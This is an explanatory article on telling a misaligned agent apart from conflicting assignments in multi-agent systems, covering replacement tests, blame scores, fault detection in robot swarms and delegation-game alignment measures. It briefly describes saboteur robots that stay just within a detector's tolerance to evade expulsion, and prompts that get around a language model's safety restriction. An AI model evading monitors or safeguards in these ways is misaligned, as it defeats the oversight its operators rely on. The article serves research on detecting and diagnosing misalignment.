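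Removing robot 3 from the corridor is quicker, but it doesn't show whether robot 3 departed from its objective. Without robot 3, robots 1 and 2 gather at the marker and dispersion falls to 0, whatever robot 3's work order said. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes the standard check of this kind, the *but-for test*, under which an action causes an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Robot 3's presence passes that test whether or not it followed its work order, because an obedient robot can still be one side of a conflict. Removing robots 1 and 2 would also have ended the conflict.

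Another mistake is to choose a substitute because it coordinates well. A robot that always joins the others will gather with robots 1 and 2 whatever the work order is, and the operator will take the improvement as proof that robot 3 was at fault. If the work order named the charger, that conclusion is wrong, because robot 3 followed the order and the substitute did not.

| What happens to robot 3 | Dispersion if it was misaligned | Dispersion if the assignments conflict | Dispersion if its camera was faulty |
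|---|---|---|---|
| It stays | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| A faithful substitute takes its place | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| The operator removes it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A merely cooperative substitute takes its place | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only replacing robot 3 with a spare robot that follows the assigned objective distinguishes misalignment from conflicting objectives. Because the spare robot's camera works, the test shows that robot 3 falls short of its assignment, but not whether the cause is misalignment or a faulty camera.

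To make the result more trustworthy, the operator can first swap robot 3 for an exact copy of itself. If dispersion changes, something about the swap itself is affecting it, such as the copy's fresh battery. If the robots are noisy, the operator needs to run each version enough times to show that the difference isn't chance. The operator also has to read the work order correctly, because a substitute that follows the wrong order is no better than the cooperative one.

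### Credit and blame scores

Researchers have developed scores that divide a group's success or failure among its members. One of the simplest is the *difference reward*, which is the group's score minus the score it would have had if one agent had taken a default action instead. If the default is to be absent, this is the removal test expressed as a number. If the corridor group scores 1 when all the robots present gather and 0 when they don't, Robot 3's difference reward is 0 − 1 = −1, whether or not it disobeyed.

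The *Shapley value* also accounts for cases where agents matter only in combination. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) adapts it to blame. The method starts from how the agents behaved and hypothetically corrects them one at a time. At each step, the corrected agents together do whatever is best for the group, while the rest behave as before. An agent's blame is the improvement from its own correction, averaged over every possible order.

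In the corridor, it is enough to correct either robot 3, which can then head for the marker, or both robots 1 and 2, which can then head for the charger. Correcting only robot 1 or only robot 2 achieves nothing, because the other still ends up three metres from robot 3. The three robots can be corrected in six orders. The improvement comes when robot 3 is corrected in four of them, when robot 1 is corrected in one, and when robot 2 is corrected in one. Robot 3 therefore gets 2/3 of the blame, and robots 1 and 2 get 1/6 each.

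None of this arithmetic uses the work orders, so the scores are the same for a misaligned robot 3 and an obedient one. They change if "correcting" an agent means replacing it with a faithful reference agent:

| Standard for correcting an agent | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever is best for the group | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Its assignment, if all three had the marker | 0 | 0 | 1 |
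| Its assignment, if only robot 3 had the charger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its assignment, if all three had the charger | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

When the assignments are the standard, the scores identify the disobedient robots and assign no blame when the assignments conflict. Triantafyllou and colleagues did not need this change because they study cooperative groups in which all agents share one return. The problem arises when someone applies their formula unchanged to agents with separate assignments.

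A score based only on outcomes can give more blame to an agent that broke no rule. Suppose two drivers collide at a junction, both below the speed limit. The second ran a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash by driving differently. The first broke no rule but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. An outcome-based score therefore gives more blame to the first driver, while a score based on duties would give more to the second. An assigned objective is a kind of duty, so a test for misalignment has to score agents on their duties.

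Even with a well-chosen standard, a rising blame score does not prove that an agent's behaviour has deteriorated. In a game from one of the paper's proofs, two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. The group earns 2 if at least one of them chooses 2 and neither chooses 1, nothing if both choose 0, and 0.9 otherwise. If both choose 0, either could recover the whole loss alone by switching to 2, so each has a Shapley blame of 1. If agent 2 instead chooses 1, the group's reward rises to 0.9, but only agent 2 can now recover the remaining 1.1, so its blame rises to 1.1 even though its choice improved the result. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that an agent's blame can rise in this way under any method that distributes the whole loss, treats equal contributors equally and gives no blame to agents that make no difference.

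### Checking an agent against a known rule

An investigator who knows the exact rule an agent should follow can measure its deviation from a single run, by calculating what the agent should have done at each step and subtracting that from what it did. In the corridor, the mean position was 4 at the start, and robot 3 moved to 5. If robot 3 was assigned to the marker, it should have moved to (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so its deviation is 3 metres at this step and every later one. If it was assigned to the charger, it should have moved to (4 + 6)/2 = 5, so its deviation is 0 throughout.

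Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010), in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, develop this idea for linear averaging. They write the process as

next values = weights × current values + deviations

and say that an agent misbehaves if its deviation is ever different from zero. This exposes the stubborn agent that consensus time could not. That agent held the number 0 while the group's average was 8. If its rule was to move halfway to the average, it should have moved to 4, so its deviation was −4. In the group of five cautious agents that took exactly as long to agree, every deviation is 0.

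The calculation is easy for someone who sees the whole network, but harder for an agent inside it, which hears only its neighbours and must infer from their messages what happened further away. Whether it can depends on the network's *connectivity*, the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that every well-behaved agent can identify k misbehaving agents if the connectivity is at least 2k + 1. A connectivity of k + 1 is enough if the misbehaving agents are merely faulty, and neither know the state of the network nor work together. Both results hold for almost any choice of weights.

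A ring has a connectivity of 2, because removing two agents that aren't next to each other splits it. Agents in a ring can therefore generally identify one broken member, but not a member that knows the network and chooses its messages to avoid being identified. Identifying that kind of member requires a connectivity of 3.

Suppose that everything an observer learns about the far side of the network comes through only 2k agents, one fewer than 2k + 1. If k of them send false values, they can choose those values so that the observer's record would look the same if the other k were at fault. The observer then can't tell from the messages which k agents sent false values. The theorem about false cost functions relies on the same kind of ambiguity, but there the investigator didn't know the honest agents' objectives, while here the observer knows every agent's rule.

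The paper calls agents *malicious* if an observer cannot distinguish their deviations from those of some other set of agents. The reasoning is that such deviations have to satisfy an exact equation, which practically never happens by accident. The word therefore describes how well agents disguise a deviation, not what they are trying to achieve. A misaligned robot that drove openly to the charger would count as faulty rather than malicious.

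The method can't detect an agent that misstates its starting value and then follows the rule perfectly, because all its deviations are zero. The false value only shifts the result by a fixed amount. In a group of five agents with equal weight, one that starts from 10 instead of its true value of 5 raises the final average by 1. The others can object only if they know which starting values are plausible.

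### Abnormal behaviour in robot swarms

Swarm engineers also compare what a robot does with what it should do. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* describes two examples. In one, robots flash lights in time with each other, and neighbours detect a fault when a robot stops flashing. In the other, by Millard, robots simulate how a neighbour should behave and compare the simulation with what they observe. This is close to a replacement test, with the simulated robot as the reference agent.

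Simulating correct behaviour requires knowing in advance what it is. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, point out that this is unrealistic if robots adapt or their surroundings change. Their detector learns what is normal while the swarm is working. Each robot in a simulated swarm of 20 watches its neighbours and records six yes-or-no features, such as whether a neighbour has moved in the past ten seconds and whether it has had another robot within 15 centimetres. A classifier modelled on the immune system learns to tolerate common patterns and pick out unusual ones. The robots then vote on which neighbours are abnormal. Tarapore and colleagues report that the system detected faults promptly and raised few false alarms.

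Flagging robots that behave unlike the rest is useful because, as *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms* notes, a partly failed robot can disrupt a whole swarm if it still communicates and influences the others. But the method relies on the swarm's members being meant to behave alike. When they aren't, a robot that behaves unusually isn't necessarily misaligned, just as the agreement between robots 1 and 2 in the corridor did not show that they were the ones following their objective.

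Tests for a misaligned agent can flag honest agents and miss careful saboteurs, even when the honest agents all have the same task. In experiments by Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), reported in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, a robot swarm had to estimate what share of a floor was white, and robots could vote to expel suspected saboteurs. The swarm expelled any robot that appeared on at least half of the submitted lists of suspects. The white tiles were in two corners, so honest robots in different places saw very different floors, and some of them were expelled. With an older detector, which allowed reports to differ from the group's average by up to 0.10, saboteurs avoided detection by reporting values 0.09 below the average and dragged the estimate towards zero.

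Zakir and colleagues made newcomers contribute ten valid estimates, instead of one, before they could vote. This mostly led to fewer wrongful expulsions, because new saboteurs could not immediately vote out honest members. The longer requirement would not protect a robot with a different assignment. The researchers expect future swarms to mix robots from several owners with competing objectives, and in such a swarm a vote could expel a robot for doing what its owner asked.

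Methods that tolerate faults without identifying the faulty agents also risk ignoring honest minorities. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (Liu, 2021) reports a result by Su and Vaidya for groups that have to agree on a single number. Without redundancy, a method can at best guarantee a compromise that gives real weight to all but f of the honest agents, where f is the largest number of agents that may be faulty. With six honest robots and one faulty one, only five honest robots are guaranteed real weight, so the sixth may have no influence even if it is obedient.

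### Predicting defection

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to recognise defection for themselves. Each agent learns to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward, and assigns a probability to every action the other agent could take. An action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely, which is 0.25 when there are four actions. The observer can then give up some of its own reward to penalise the defector. It imposes larger penalties for more harmful actions, and penalises an agent less often if earlier penalties have had no effect.

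One of the test games, *Foraging*, has twelve agents. Ordinary agents pick berries worth 3 points. Special agents can also pick forbidden berries worth 4, but doing so permanently reduces the value of the ordinary berries to 1. With the fines in place, the special agents learned not to pick the forbidden berries, and the group earned about 439 points. It earned about 61 when the researchers replaced the trained predictor with a random one. The label is therefore useful for raising the group's total.

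The label would be wrong as a diagnosis of misalignment. The special agents' assigned objective is to maximise their own reward, and a forbidden berry gives more reward than an ordinary one. An agent that picks it is following its assignment, and the damage to the others comes from a conflict between the rewards. The label would coincide with misalignment only if someone had also assigned the special agents to leave those berries alone. The predictor could also miss a misaligned agent. If an owner sent a special agent to collect forbidden berries and it ignored the order, it would be misaligned, but it would harm nobody, so nothing would trigger the predictor.

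The two self-driving cars from the first example would accuse each other. When the first car is on the motorway, it gets 3 if the second car joins it and 6 if the second car stays away. Training pushes the predictor towards the action that lowers the observer's reward, while a second term keeps the probabilities spread out. If that term has a weight of 1, the best prediction gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to the power of minus the observer's reward, so joining the motorway gets

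e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.95

This is far above the threshold of 0.5 for two actions, so the first car would label the second a defector. The second would label the first a defector by the same calculation, although both are serving their passengers.

### Inferring what an agent pursues

All these methods compare an agent with some standard. Another approach is to infer the objective that would explain the agent's behaviour and compare it with the assigned one. This is difficult because behaviour depends on competence as well as objectives. Robot 3's movements fitted both a wrong target and a faulty camera. They would also fit a robot trying to stay as far from the charger as possible but doing the exact opposite of what that requires.

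*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that this problem is general. The paper describes behaviour as the product of an objective and a *planner*, which turns objectives into actions, well or badly. For any behaviour and any objective, some planner would produce that behaviour from that objective. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the agent is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does. Another is that it is perfectly irrational and wants the reverse. Even a complete record of what the agent would do in every situation doesn't rule these out, so the investigator has to assume something about the agent's competence.

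Such assumptions are often reasonable in practice, and they make tests in other settings informative. Suppose the operator extends the earlier test with the marker by considering three explanations and changing one thing at a time. The table shows where robot 3 would head in each case.

| Explanation | Marker moves to 2 | Charger moves to 8 | Robot gets a new camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pursues the charger | 6 | 8 | 6 |
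| It pursues the marker, but its camera is six metres out | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| It pursues a point six metres past the marker | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Moving either object identifies the robot that seeks the charger but doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations. Installing a new camera does, because it changes the robot's competence but not its objective. This is a replacement test on a part instead of a whole robot. Yadav and colleagues did something similar when they automated one side of o3's exchanges at a time. The conclusion depends on the new part changing nothing else. If the robot's software had learned to compensate for the old camera, a working one might send the robot to the wrong place.

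The replacement test compares the original agent's results with those of a faithful one, so the operator doesn't need to know what the original was pursuing. Armstrong and Mindermann's finding is therefore less of a problem for the test itself. The finding matters once the test has flagged a robot and someone must decide whether to retrain it or buy a camera.

### When the replacement test misleads

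The other agents may have adapted to the one under test. Suppose robot 3 used to ram its neighbours, and they have learned to keep well away from any robot in its place. They will still avoid a faithful substitute, so the operator may wrongly blame the assignments. Letting the others retrain alongside the substitute removes this error, but any improvement may then be partly due to the extra training. Giving the original robot's partners the same amount of retraining makes the comparison fair.

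Agents can also react to each other within a single run. In an example that Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss in their 2022 paper, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin, who poisons the coffee only if the antidote is already there, adds the poison. The victim survives. Without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison, so the victim would have survived anyway. But a replay that removes the antidote and keeps the poison kills the victim, which makes it seem that the bodyguard saved a life. Replays in which the partners repeat their recorded moves can therefore give the wrong answer, and a proper replacement test has to let the partners respond. In simulations of a card game called Goofspiel, taking better account of how the players' actions depended on each other changed their degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending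 on the scoring method.

Some tasks have several good solutions, and a faithful substitute may choose a different one from its partners. In the game with two docks, suppose one robot waits at the north dock and the other, misaligned, parks in a corner. If a faithful substitute that habitually uses the south dock replaces the misaligned robot, the two robots still won't meet, and the assignments will seem to conflict. Trying several substitutes with different habits helps, since one successful meeting shows that the assignments are compatible.

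In the same situation, a replacement test can wrongly implicate a robot that follows its objective. If one robot always uses the north dock and the other always uses the south, replacing either with a robot that has the opposite habit fixes the failure. An operator who replaced only one robot would blame that robot. Replacing each in turn would show that the robots lack a shared convention.

Two agents may also depart from their objectives at once. If the operator assigned the charger to all three robots in the corridor, robots 1 and 2 are both disobeying. Replacing only robot 1 sends it to the charger with robot 3 but leaves robot 2 behind, so dispersion is still 1.41. Replacing only robot 2 or only robot 3 also gives 1.41. Replacing robots 1 and 2 together brings dispersion to 0, so an operator who tested only single replacements would wrongly conclude that the assignments conflict.

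Triantafyllou and colleagues observed the same effect in a simulation with four agents, where the group was rewarded only if enough of them changed course. When at least two had to change together, a score based on correcting one agent at a time assigned no blame to any agent. Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination of agents, but ten agents have 1,023 possible combinations. A first test that needs less computation is to replace all the agents with faithful ones. If the failure disappears, at least one of the original agents was at fault, and it is worth searching for the smallest group responsible.

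Measuring more than dispersion also helps. Replacing robot 1 alone halves the robots' average distance from their assigned targets, from 4 metres to 2, but doesn't change dispersion.

Finally, many systems cannot be rerun to see what would have happened if the agent had obeyed. Suppose a delivery robot was told to take the right aisle of a warehouse but took the left and got stuck in a jam. According to the logs, each aisle jams on half of all days, but nobody has ever recorded both aisles on the same day. An obedient robot would also have got stuck if one cause blocks both aisles at once, but it would have got through if the right aisle is always clear when the left is jammed. The logs are consistent with both explanations. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that, when chance plays a part, even a correct model of the probabilities may not determine what would have happened in a particular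 case. They had to choose a family of causal models for their experiments, and they warn that this choice can strongly affect which actions count as causes.

The log is still proof that the robot disobeyed. A simulation can also show how often an obedient robot gets through on average, which is usually enough to decide whether to repair this one. But determining whether its disobedience caused that day's delay requires an assumption about the aisles that can't be checked against the logs.

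## Measuring both causes in the same game

A payoff table can show that assignments conflict, and the replacement test can show that an agent departs from its own assignment. Sourbut and colleagues examine both problems together in a *delegation game*, which has one payoff table for the agents and another for their *principals*, the people they act for. Both tables cover the same outcomes.

The agents' payoff table comes from the example of the two self-driving cars. A is the motorway, B is the beachfront road, and AB means that the first car takes the motorway and the second takes the beachfront road. The first car pursues payoffs of (3, 6, 2, 0) for AA, AB, BA and BB, in that order, and the second pursues (3, 2, 6, 0). As before, both cars choose the motorway.

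### One jam, two sets of passengers

The cause of the jam depends on what the passengers want. The two cases below are invented to illustrate this. They keep the paper's payoffs for the cars but change the passengers.

In the first case, the passengers are rivals. Each wants a quick trip, and each car pursues exactly its passenger's payoffs. In the other case, the first car takes a patient to hospital and her family follows in the second. The family cares only about how well the patient's journey goes, so both principals have the payoffs (3, 6, 2, 0), but the second car still pursues a quick trip for itself.

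Both cases end in the same jam, with a payoff of 3 for each principal. With the rival passengers, both cars are faithful but their assignments conflict. On the hospital trip, the principals agree completely but the second car is misaligned.

### Putting the payoffs on one scale

Payoffs can be compared only on a common scale, because different numbers can represent the same preferences. A passenger who rates the four outcomes (3, 2, 6, 0) would make the same choices, even between gambles, as one who rates them (300, 200, 600, 0). Adding a constant to every payoff also leaves those choices unchanged. Sourbut and colleagues therefore *normalise* each list of payoffs by subtracting a typical value and dividing by the size of what remains. In their experiments, the typical value is the mean and the size is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squares.

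For the first car, the mean is 11/4, or 2.75. Subtracting it leaves (0.25, 3.25, −0.75, −2.75). The squares add up to 18.75, so the norm is 4.33, and dividing by it gives

first car: (0.06, 0.75, −0.17, −0.64)

second car: (0.06, −0.17, 0.75, −0.64)

Every normalised list has a length of 1, so two lists are at most 2 apart. They are 2 apart when one is the negative of the other.

### The two alignment measures

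*Individual alignment* compares an agent with its principal:

individual alignment = 1 − ½ × distance between their normalised payoffs

An agent's individual alignment is 1 if its preferences are identical to its principal's and 0 if they are opposite. On the hospital trip, the second car's normalised payoffs differ from its principal's by 0.924 in each of outcomes AB and BA. The distance between them is √(0.924² + 0.924²), or 1.31, so the second car's individual alignment is 1 − 1.31/2, or about 0.35. The first car's individual alignment is 1. With the rival passengers, both cars score 1.

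The second car's score of 0.35 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.15 between the two lists. With this choice of mean and norm, the distance equals √(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is that correlation, so unrelated preferences (ρ = 0) score 0.29 rather than 0.5.

*Collective alignment* measures how far the members of a group agree. It compares each member's normalised payoffs with the group's combined payoffs:

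collective alignment = 1 − weighted average distance from the combined payoffs

The score is the norm of the players' summed payoffs, after subtracting each player's mean, divided by the sum of their individual norms. Players with larger norms count for more. The score is 1 if everyone has the same preferences and 0 if the payoffs cancel out, as in a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

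The rival passengers' payoff lists have equal norms, so their combined payoffs are the simple average of the two normalised lists, (0.06, 0.29, 0.29, −0.64). Each passenger is 0.65 away from this average, and their collective alignment is about 0.35. On the hospital trip, the principals' collective alignment is 1. The figure of 0.35 appears in both cases because the same two lists disagree, but they belong to the two passengers in the rival case and to the second car and its principal on the hospital trip.

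The investigator has to calculate collective alignment for the principals as well as the cars. The cars pursue the same payoffs in both cases, so their collective alignment is 0.35 each time.

### The two capability measures

*Individual capability* is the share of its possible gain that an agent achieves, given what the others do:

individual capability = (achieved − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible)

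When the second car is on the motorway, the first can get 3 by joining it or 2 by taking the beachfront. It gets 3, so its capability is 1. A car that tossed a coin would average 2.5 and score 0.5. Capability measures how well an agent pursues its own payoffs, whatever they are, so a misaligned car can score 1.

*Collective capability* measures how far the agents escape the losses caused by each acting for itself. For agents with perfect individual capability, it is

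collective capability = (welfare achieved − welfare at the worst equilibrium) / (best welfare − welfare at the worst equilibrium)

Welfare here is the agents' average payoff. The cars average 3, the same as at their only equilibrium, and the best average they could get is 4. Their collective capability is therefore (3 − 3)/(4 − 3), or 0. If they took turns on the motorway, it would be 1. For less capable agents, the welfare subtracted in the numerator is the lowest that agents with their level of skill could settle at.

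The definition does not depend on how the agents cooperate, whether by promises, messages or social norms. Treating a mechanism such as a traffic light as part of the game would change the payoffs and the equilibrium. Sourbut and colleagues decided against this to keep the agents' ability to cooperate separate from the agreement between their objectives.

| | Rival passengers | Hospital trip |
|---|---|---|
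| Average payoff to the principals | 3 | 3 |
| Individual capability of each car | 1 | 1 |
| Collective capability of the cars | 0 | 0 |
| Collective alignment of the cars | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Individual alignment of the first car | 1 | 1 |
| Individual alignment of the second car | 1 | 0.35 |
| Collective alignment of the principals | 0.35 | 1 |
| Best attainable average for the principals | 4 | 6 |

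### What a repair would achieve

Suppose an engineer repairs the second car on the hospital trip so that it pursues its principal's payoffs of (3, 6, 2, 0). With the first car on the motorway, the second now gets 6 by taking the beachfront and 3 by joining the jam, so it takes the beachfront. The principals' average rises from 3 to 6. With the rival passengers, neither car needs repair, and the best attainable average is 4, when one passenger gets 6 and the other 2.

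A rule that the cars take turns would raise the average from 3 to 4 in both cases. On repeated hospital trips, both principals would get 6 when the first car had the motorway and 2 when it didn't. Because the gain is the same in both cases, an operator who tried only this rule would learn nothing about the cause, and on the hospital trip would miss the larger gain from repairing the second car.

A single misalignment score is also less informative than separate ones. The score that Kierans and colleagues propose can cover a population of people and machines together. Here the two cars and their two principals make four members, or six pairs. With the rival passengers, the members split two against two, so four pairs conflict and the score is 0.67. On the hospital trip, the second car disagrees with the other three members, so three pairs conflict and the score is 0.5. The scores differ, but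 the score would also be 0.5 if the first car were the one that disagreed with the other three.

### How much the scores say about losses

Sourbut and colleagues prove that their four measures can vary independently. Whatever values three of them take, the fourth can still be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the game. Excellent individual alignment is therefore no evidence that the agents will work well together.

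Faithful agents can even lose almost all of the payoff available to them. The proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, each agent might get 0.99 if both cooperate and 0.01 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other agent gets 0. Both agents share their principals' preferences exactly and always choose their best response, so they both defect and get 0.01 each instead of 0.99.

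Strong agreement between the agents does not prevent this. In the *Traveller's Dilemma*, two players each name a price, and both receive roughly the lower of the two, with a small bonus for whoever named it. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both name the lowest price allowed. As the number of possible prices grows, the bonus shrinks relative to the amounts at stake, and collective alignment approaches 1. But the loss at that equilibrium approaches the whole range of payoffs, because the bonus, almost the only thing the players disagree about, still drives their choices.

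Together, the measures limit how much the principals can lose. The principals' *regret* is the gap between their best attainable average and the average they get. Sourbut and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ (4K/n) × Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

Here n is the number of agents, IAᵢ is agent i's individual alignment, and mᵢ is the norm of its principal's payoffs. CC is collective capability. The agents' welfare is w* at best, w₀ at the worst equilibrium, and wₑ at the worst outcome that agents of their skill could settle at. The ratio r compares the scale of the principals' payoffs with that of the agents'. K depends on the choice of norm and can be 1 for the Euclidean norm. The remainder R covers differences in scale between principals and is 0 in both cases here, where r is 1.

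With the rival passengers, the alignment term is 0 and the bracket is 0 + 1 × (4 − 3), so the regret is at most 1, which is also the true regret. On the hospital trip, the alignment term is 2 × 4.33 × 0.65, or 5.7, and the limit is 6.7. The true regret is only 3 and could never exceed 6 in this game, so the limit isn't useful here. In random games, Sourbut and colleagues found that the limit became looser as the games grew larger or the scores fell. The terms also don't measure how much of the loss each cause accounts for. On the hospital trip, the capability term adds 1 to the limit, but repairing the second car's objective recovers the whole loss and brings that term to 0 as well.

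The loss from disagreement between the principals is the gap between everyone getting their favourite outcome at once and the best outcome that is possible. A companion formula shows that this gap is at most (K/n) × Σ mᵢ × (1 − the principals' collective alignment). For the rival passengers, the limit is 2.8 and the true gap is 6 − 4 = 2. Improving the cars cannot close this gap while the roads and the passengers' wishes stay the same.

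Normalising discards information about how much each principal stands to gain or lose. Suppose the second rival passenger's payoffs were ten times as large, (30, 20, 60, 0). Both cars would still have perfect individual alignment. The cars' average payoff would be 4 in both AB and BA, but the passengers' average would be 13 in AB and 31 in BA. Cars with perfect scores for individual alignment, individual capability and collective capability could therefore choose AB, which is much worse for the passengers on average. Sourbut and colleagues prove only that such agents reach an outcome where no principal could do better without another doing worse. To guarantee the best average, the relative scales of the agents' payoffs must also match those of the principals.

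### Estimating the scores

So far the investigator has known both tables in full. Sourbut and colleagues also tested how well an investigator could estimate the measures from samples. They generated 100 random games, with between about ten and 10,000 outcomes each, and assumed that each sample recorded an outcome and the payoffs to every agent and principal. They found alignment far easier to estimate than capability.

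Alignment is easier to measure because the investigator can apply the formulas to the outcomes in the sample. The sample still has to include more than the usual outcome. If the cars always jam, the sample contains only AA, where the second car and its principal both get 3, and one pair of payoffs can't show whether their preferences agree. Two outcomes are not enough either. On the hospital trip, the true score is 0.35, but AA and AB alone would suggest that the second car is perfectly opposed to its principal, since its payoff falls from 3 to 2 while the principal's rises from 3 to 6. AA and BB alone would suggest perfect agreement, since both payoffs fall from 3 to 0.

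Capability is harder to measure because it requires comparing what the agents did with what they could have done, and a group with a fixed level of skill may never produce those other outcomes. The investigator also has to observe the agents alone and together. Agents that do well alone may be unable to cooperate, so poor results together do not show that any of them is incompetent.

Even with both kinds of observation, and payoffs that are never negative, Sourbut and colleagues can give only upper limits. For collective capability, the limit is the group's lowest observed welfare divided by its highest. If the two cars are seen both jamming, with an average payoff of 3, and taking different roads, with an average of 4, the limit is 0.75. Their true collective capability is 0 if they do no better than the equilibrium when they jam. If they jam on every recorded trip, the limit is 3/3, or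 1, which could mislead an investigator into reporting that their collective capability could be perfect.

### What the method needs in practice

The agents' payoffs are the hardest data to obtain. An investigator can ask principals to rate a list of outcomes, but can't ask a warehouse robot to do the same. The reward used in training is a starting point, but a trained agent may pursue something else, which is the fault the investigator is looking for. Offering an agent choices between outcomes gives better evidence, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that inferring payoffs from choices requires an assumption about how competently the agent chooses. The samples in the estimation experiments included the agents' payoffs, so the finding that alignment is easy to estimate doesn't account for the difficulty of obtaining them.

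*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) avoids part of this problem by defining *within-range regret*, which is what a principal loses by describing their wishes honestly instead of in whatever way gets the best result from the agent. Suppose a passenger wants to travel at 110 km/h, and the car always drives 10 km/h slower than requested. An honest request gets 100, but asking for 120 would get 110. Within-range regret is positive because the car can travel at 110 but doesn't when asked honestly. If a limiter holds the car to 100, no request can get 110, so within-range regret is zero even though the passenger has a less capable car.

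An investigator can look for this difference by rewording an agent's instructions and asking the principal to rate the results, without knowing what the agent pursues. But a positive result does not always indicate a fault. The paper proves that no safety restriction can change an agent's behaviour while keeping the best action for the user reachable and making honest requests the user's best choice. If a developer deliberately restricts a language model and some other prompt gets around the restriction, the user's within-range regret will be positive even though the model is doing what the developer wanted.

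Observing agents alone and together is easier. In one setting in *Worse Together*, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared a token budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinator that received every request achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they couldn't. Because the same model reached 64% when it had all the information and control, most of the gap between 30% and 64% came from dividing the work among agents. *Worse Together* also includes a solo version, in which one user's agent had no competition for the budget. These comparisons help assess capability but not individual alignment, because they don't show whether each agent pursued its own user's objective.

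Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) for agents with a shared goal. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a complication of infection that the task treated as fatal if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. The two targets could not both be met on this data, so the agents had to choose a balance. Each team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

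With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which agents focused on their own parts of the program and were less likely to check whether the whole was safe. Judged by the team's goal, the loss looks like low collective capability, since the agents shared that goal and the same model did better alone. But a coder who ignored the rest of the program was following its assignment, so if each coder is judged only on its own module, the fault lies in how the manager divided the work.

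### Measures of a game and measures of play

The two alignment measures are *global*, meaning that they depend only on the payoff tables. The two capability measures are *local*, meaning that they also depend on how the agents play.

Researchers can also measure alignment locally, which takes less information. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) studies extra rewards that designers add during training to guide a team of agents. It measures *incentive alignment* as the correlation between two agents' step-by-step rewards, averaged over all pairs, and treats negative or near-zero values as possible signs of conflict. An engineer can calculate this from a log of rewards, without listing the outcomes that never occurred.

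But the same game can then get very different scores, depending on how the cars play. If the two cars choose roads by tossing coins, all four outcomes are equally common and the correlation between their payoffs is 0.15. Taking turns on the motorway is the best that the rival passengers can do, but one car then gets 6 whenever the other gets 2, so the correlation is −1, the lowest possible score. If the cars jam on every trip, their payoffs never vary and the correlation is undefined.

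Sourbut and colleagues point out that their distance becomes a local measure of this kind if it weights outcomes by how often they occur. They prefer to give every outcome some weight, because two players can disagree about outcomes that never happen. Those outcomes matter for diagnosis. On the hospital trip, for example, the family and its car disagree about AB, which doesn't occur until somebody repairs the car.

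Global measures have the opposite weakness, because an outcome that nobody expects can dominate them. Suppose an analyst adds a fifth outcome to the table, a collision worth −100 to everyone. The second car's individual alignment on the hospital trip rises from 0.35 to 0.97, and so does the collective alignment of the rival passengers. The cars still jam, but the scores rise because everyone's agreement about the collision outweighs their disagreement about roads. Giving the collision a small weight would reduce the effect, but the score would then depend partly on the analyst's judgement of which outcomes are plausible.

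The scores also depend on the choice of norm. In a worked example, Sourbut and colleagues subtract the midpoint of each range instead of the mean, and measure distance by the largest single difference. The passengers' payoffs are (2, 3, 4, 3) and (3, 3, 6, 0), and the two cars' individual alignment scores are 0.33 and 0.83. With the mean and the Euclidean norm, the same payoffs give 0.24 and 0.90. The first car is the worse match either way, but scores from different versions of the formula are not comparable. Sourbut and colleagues note that the largest-difference version also does not meet one of the paper's own requirements, because it can give the lowest score to preferences that are not fully opposite.

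### More principals, longer chains and longer games

The model gives each agent exactly one principal, but many real systems do not fit that pattern. Rauba and colleagues describe systems in which one supervisor divides a task among several agents. The supervisor may not know what kind of agent it has chosen or see what the agent does afterwards.

With a single principal, an analyst using these measures can attribute a conflict to the wrong cause. The retailer with an inventory agent and a cash-flow agent wants healthy profits. If the analyst enters profit as the principal's payoff for both agents, the principals' collective alignment is automatically 1, and any shortfall in the agents' pursuit of profit shows up as individual misalignment. But the company had given the two agents conflicting assignments, and both obeyed. If the analyst instead enters each agent's written assignment as its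 principal's payoffs, the conflict shows up in the principals' collective alignment. The analyst can separately compare the assignments with the company's profits to find out whether the company asked for the right things.

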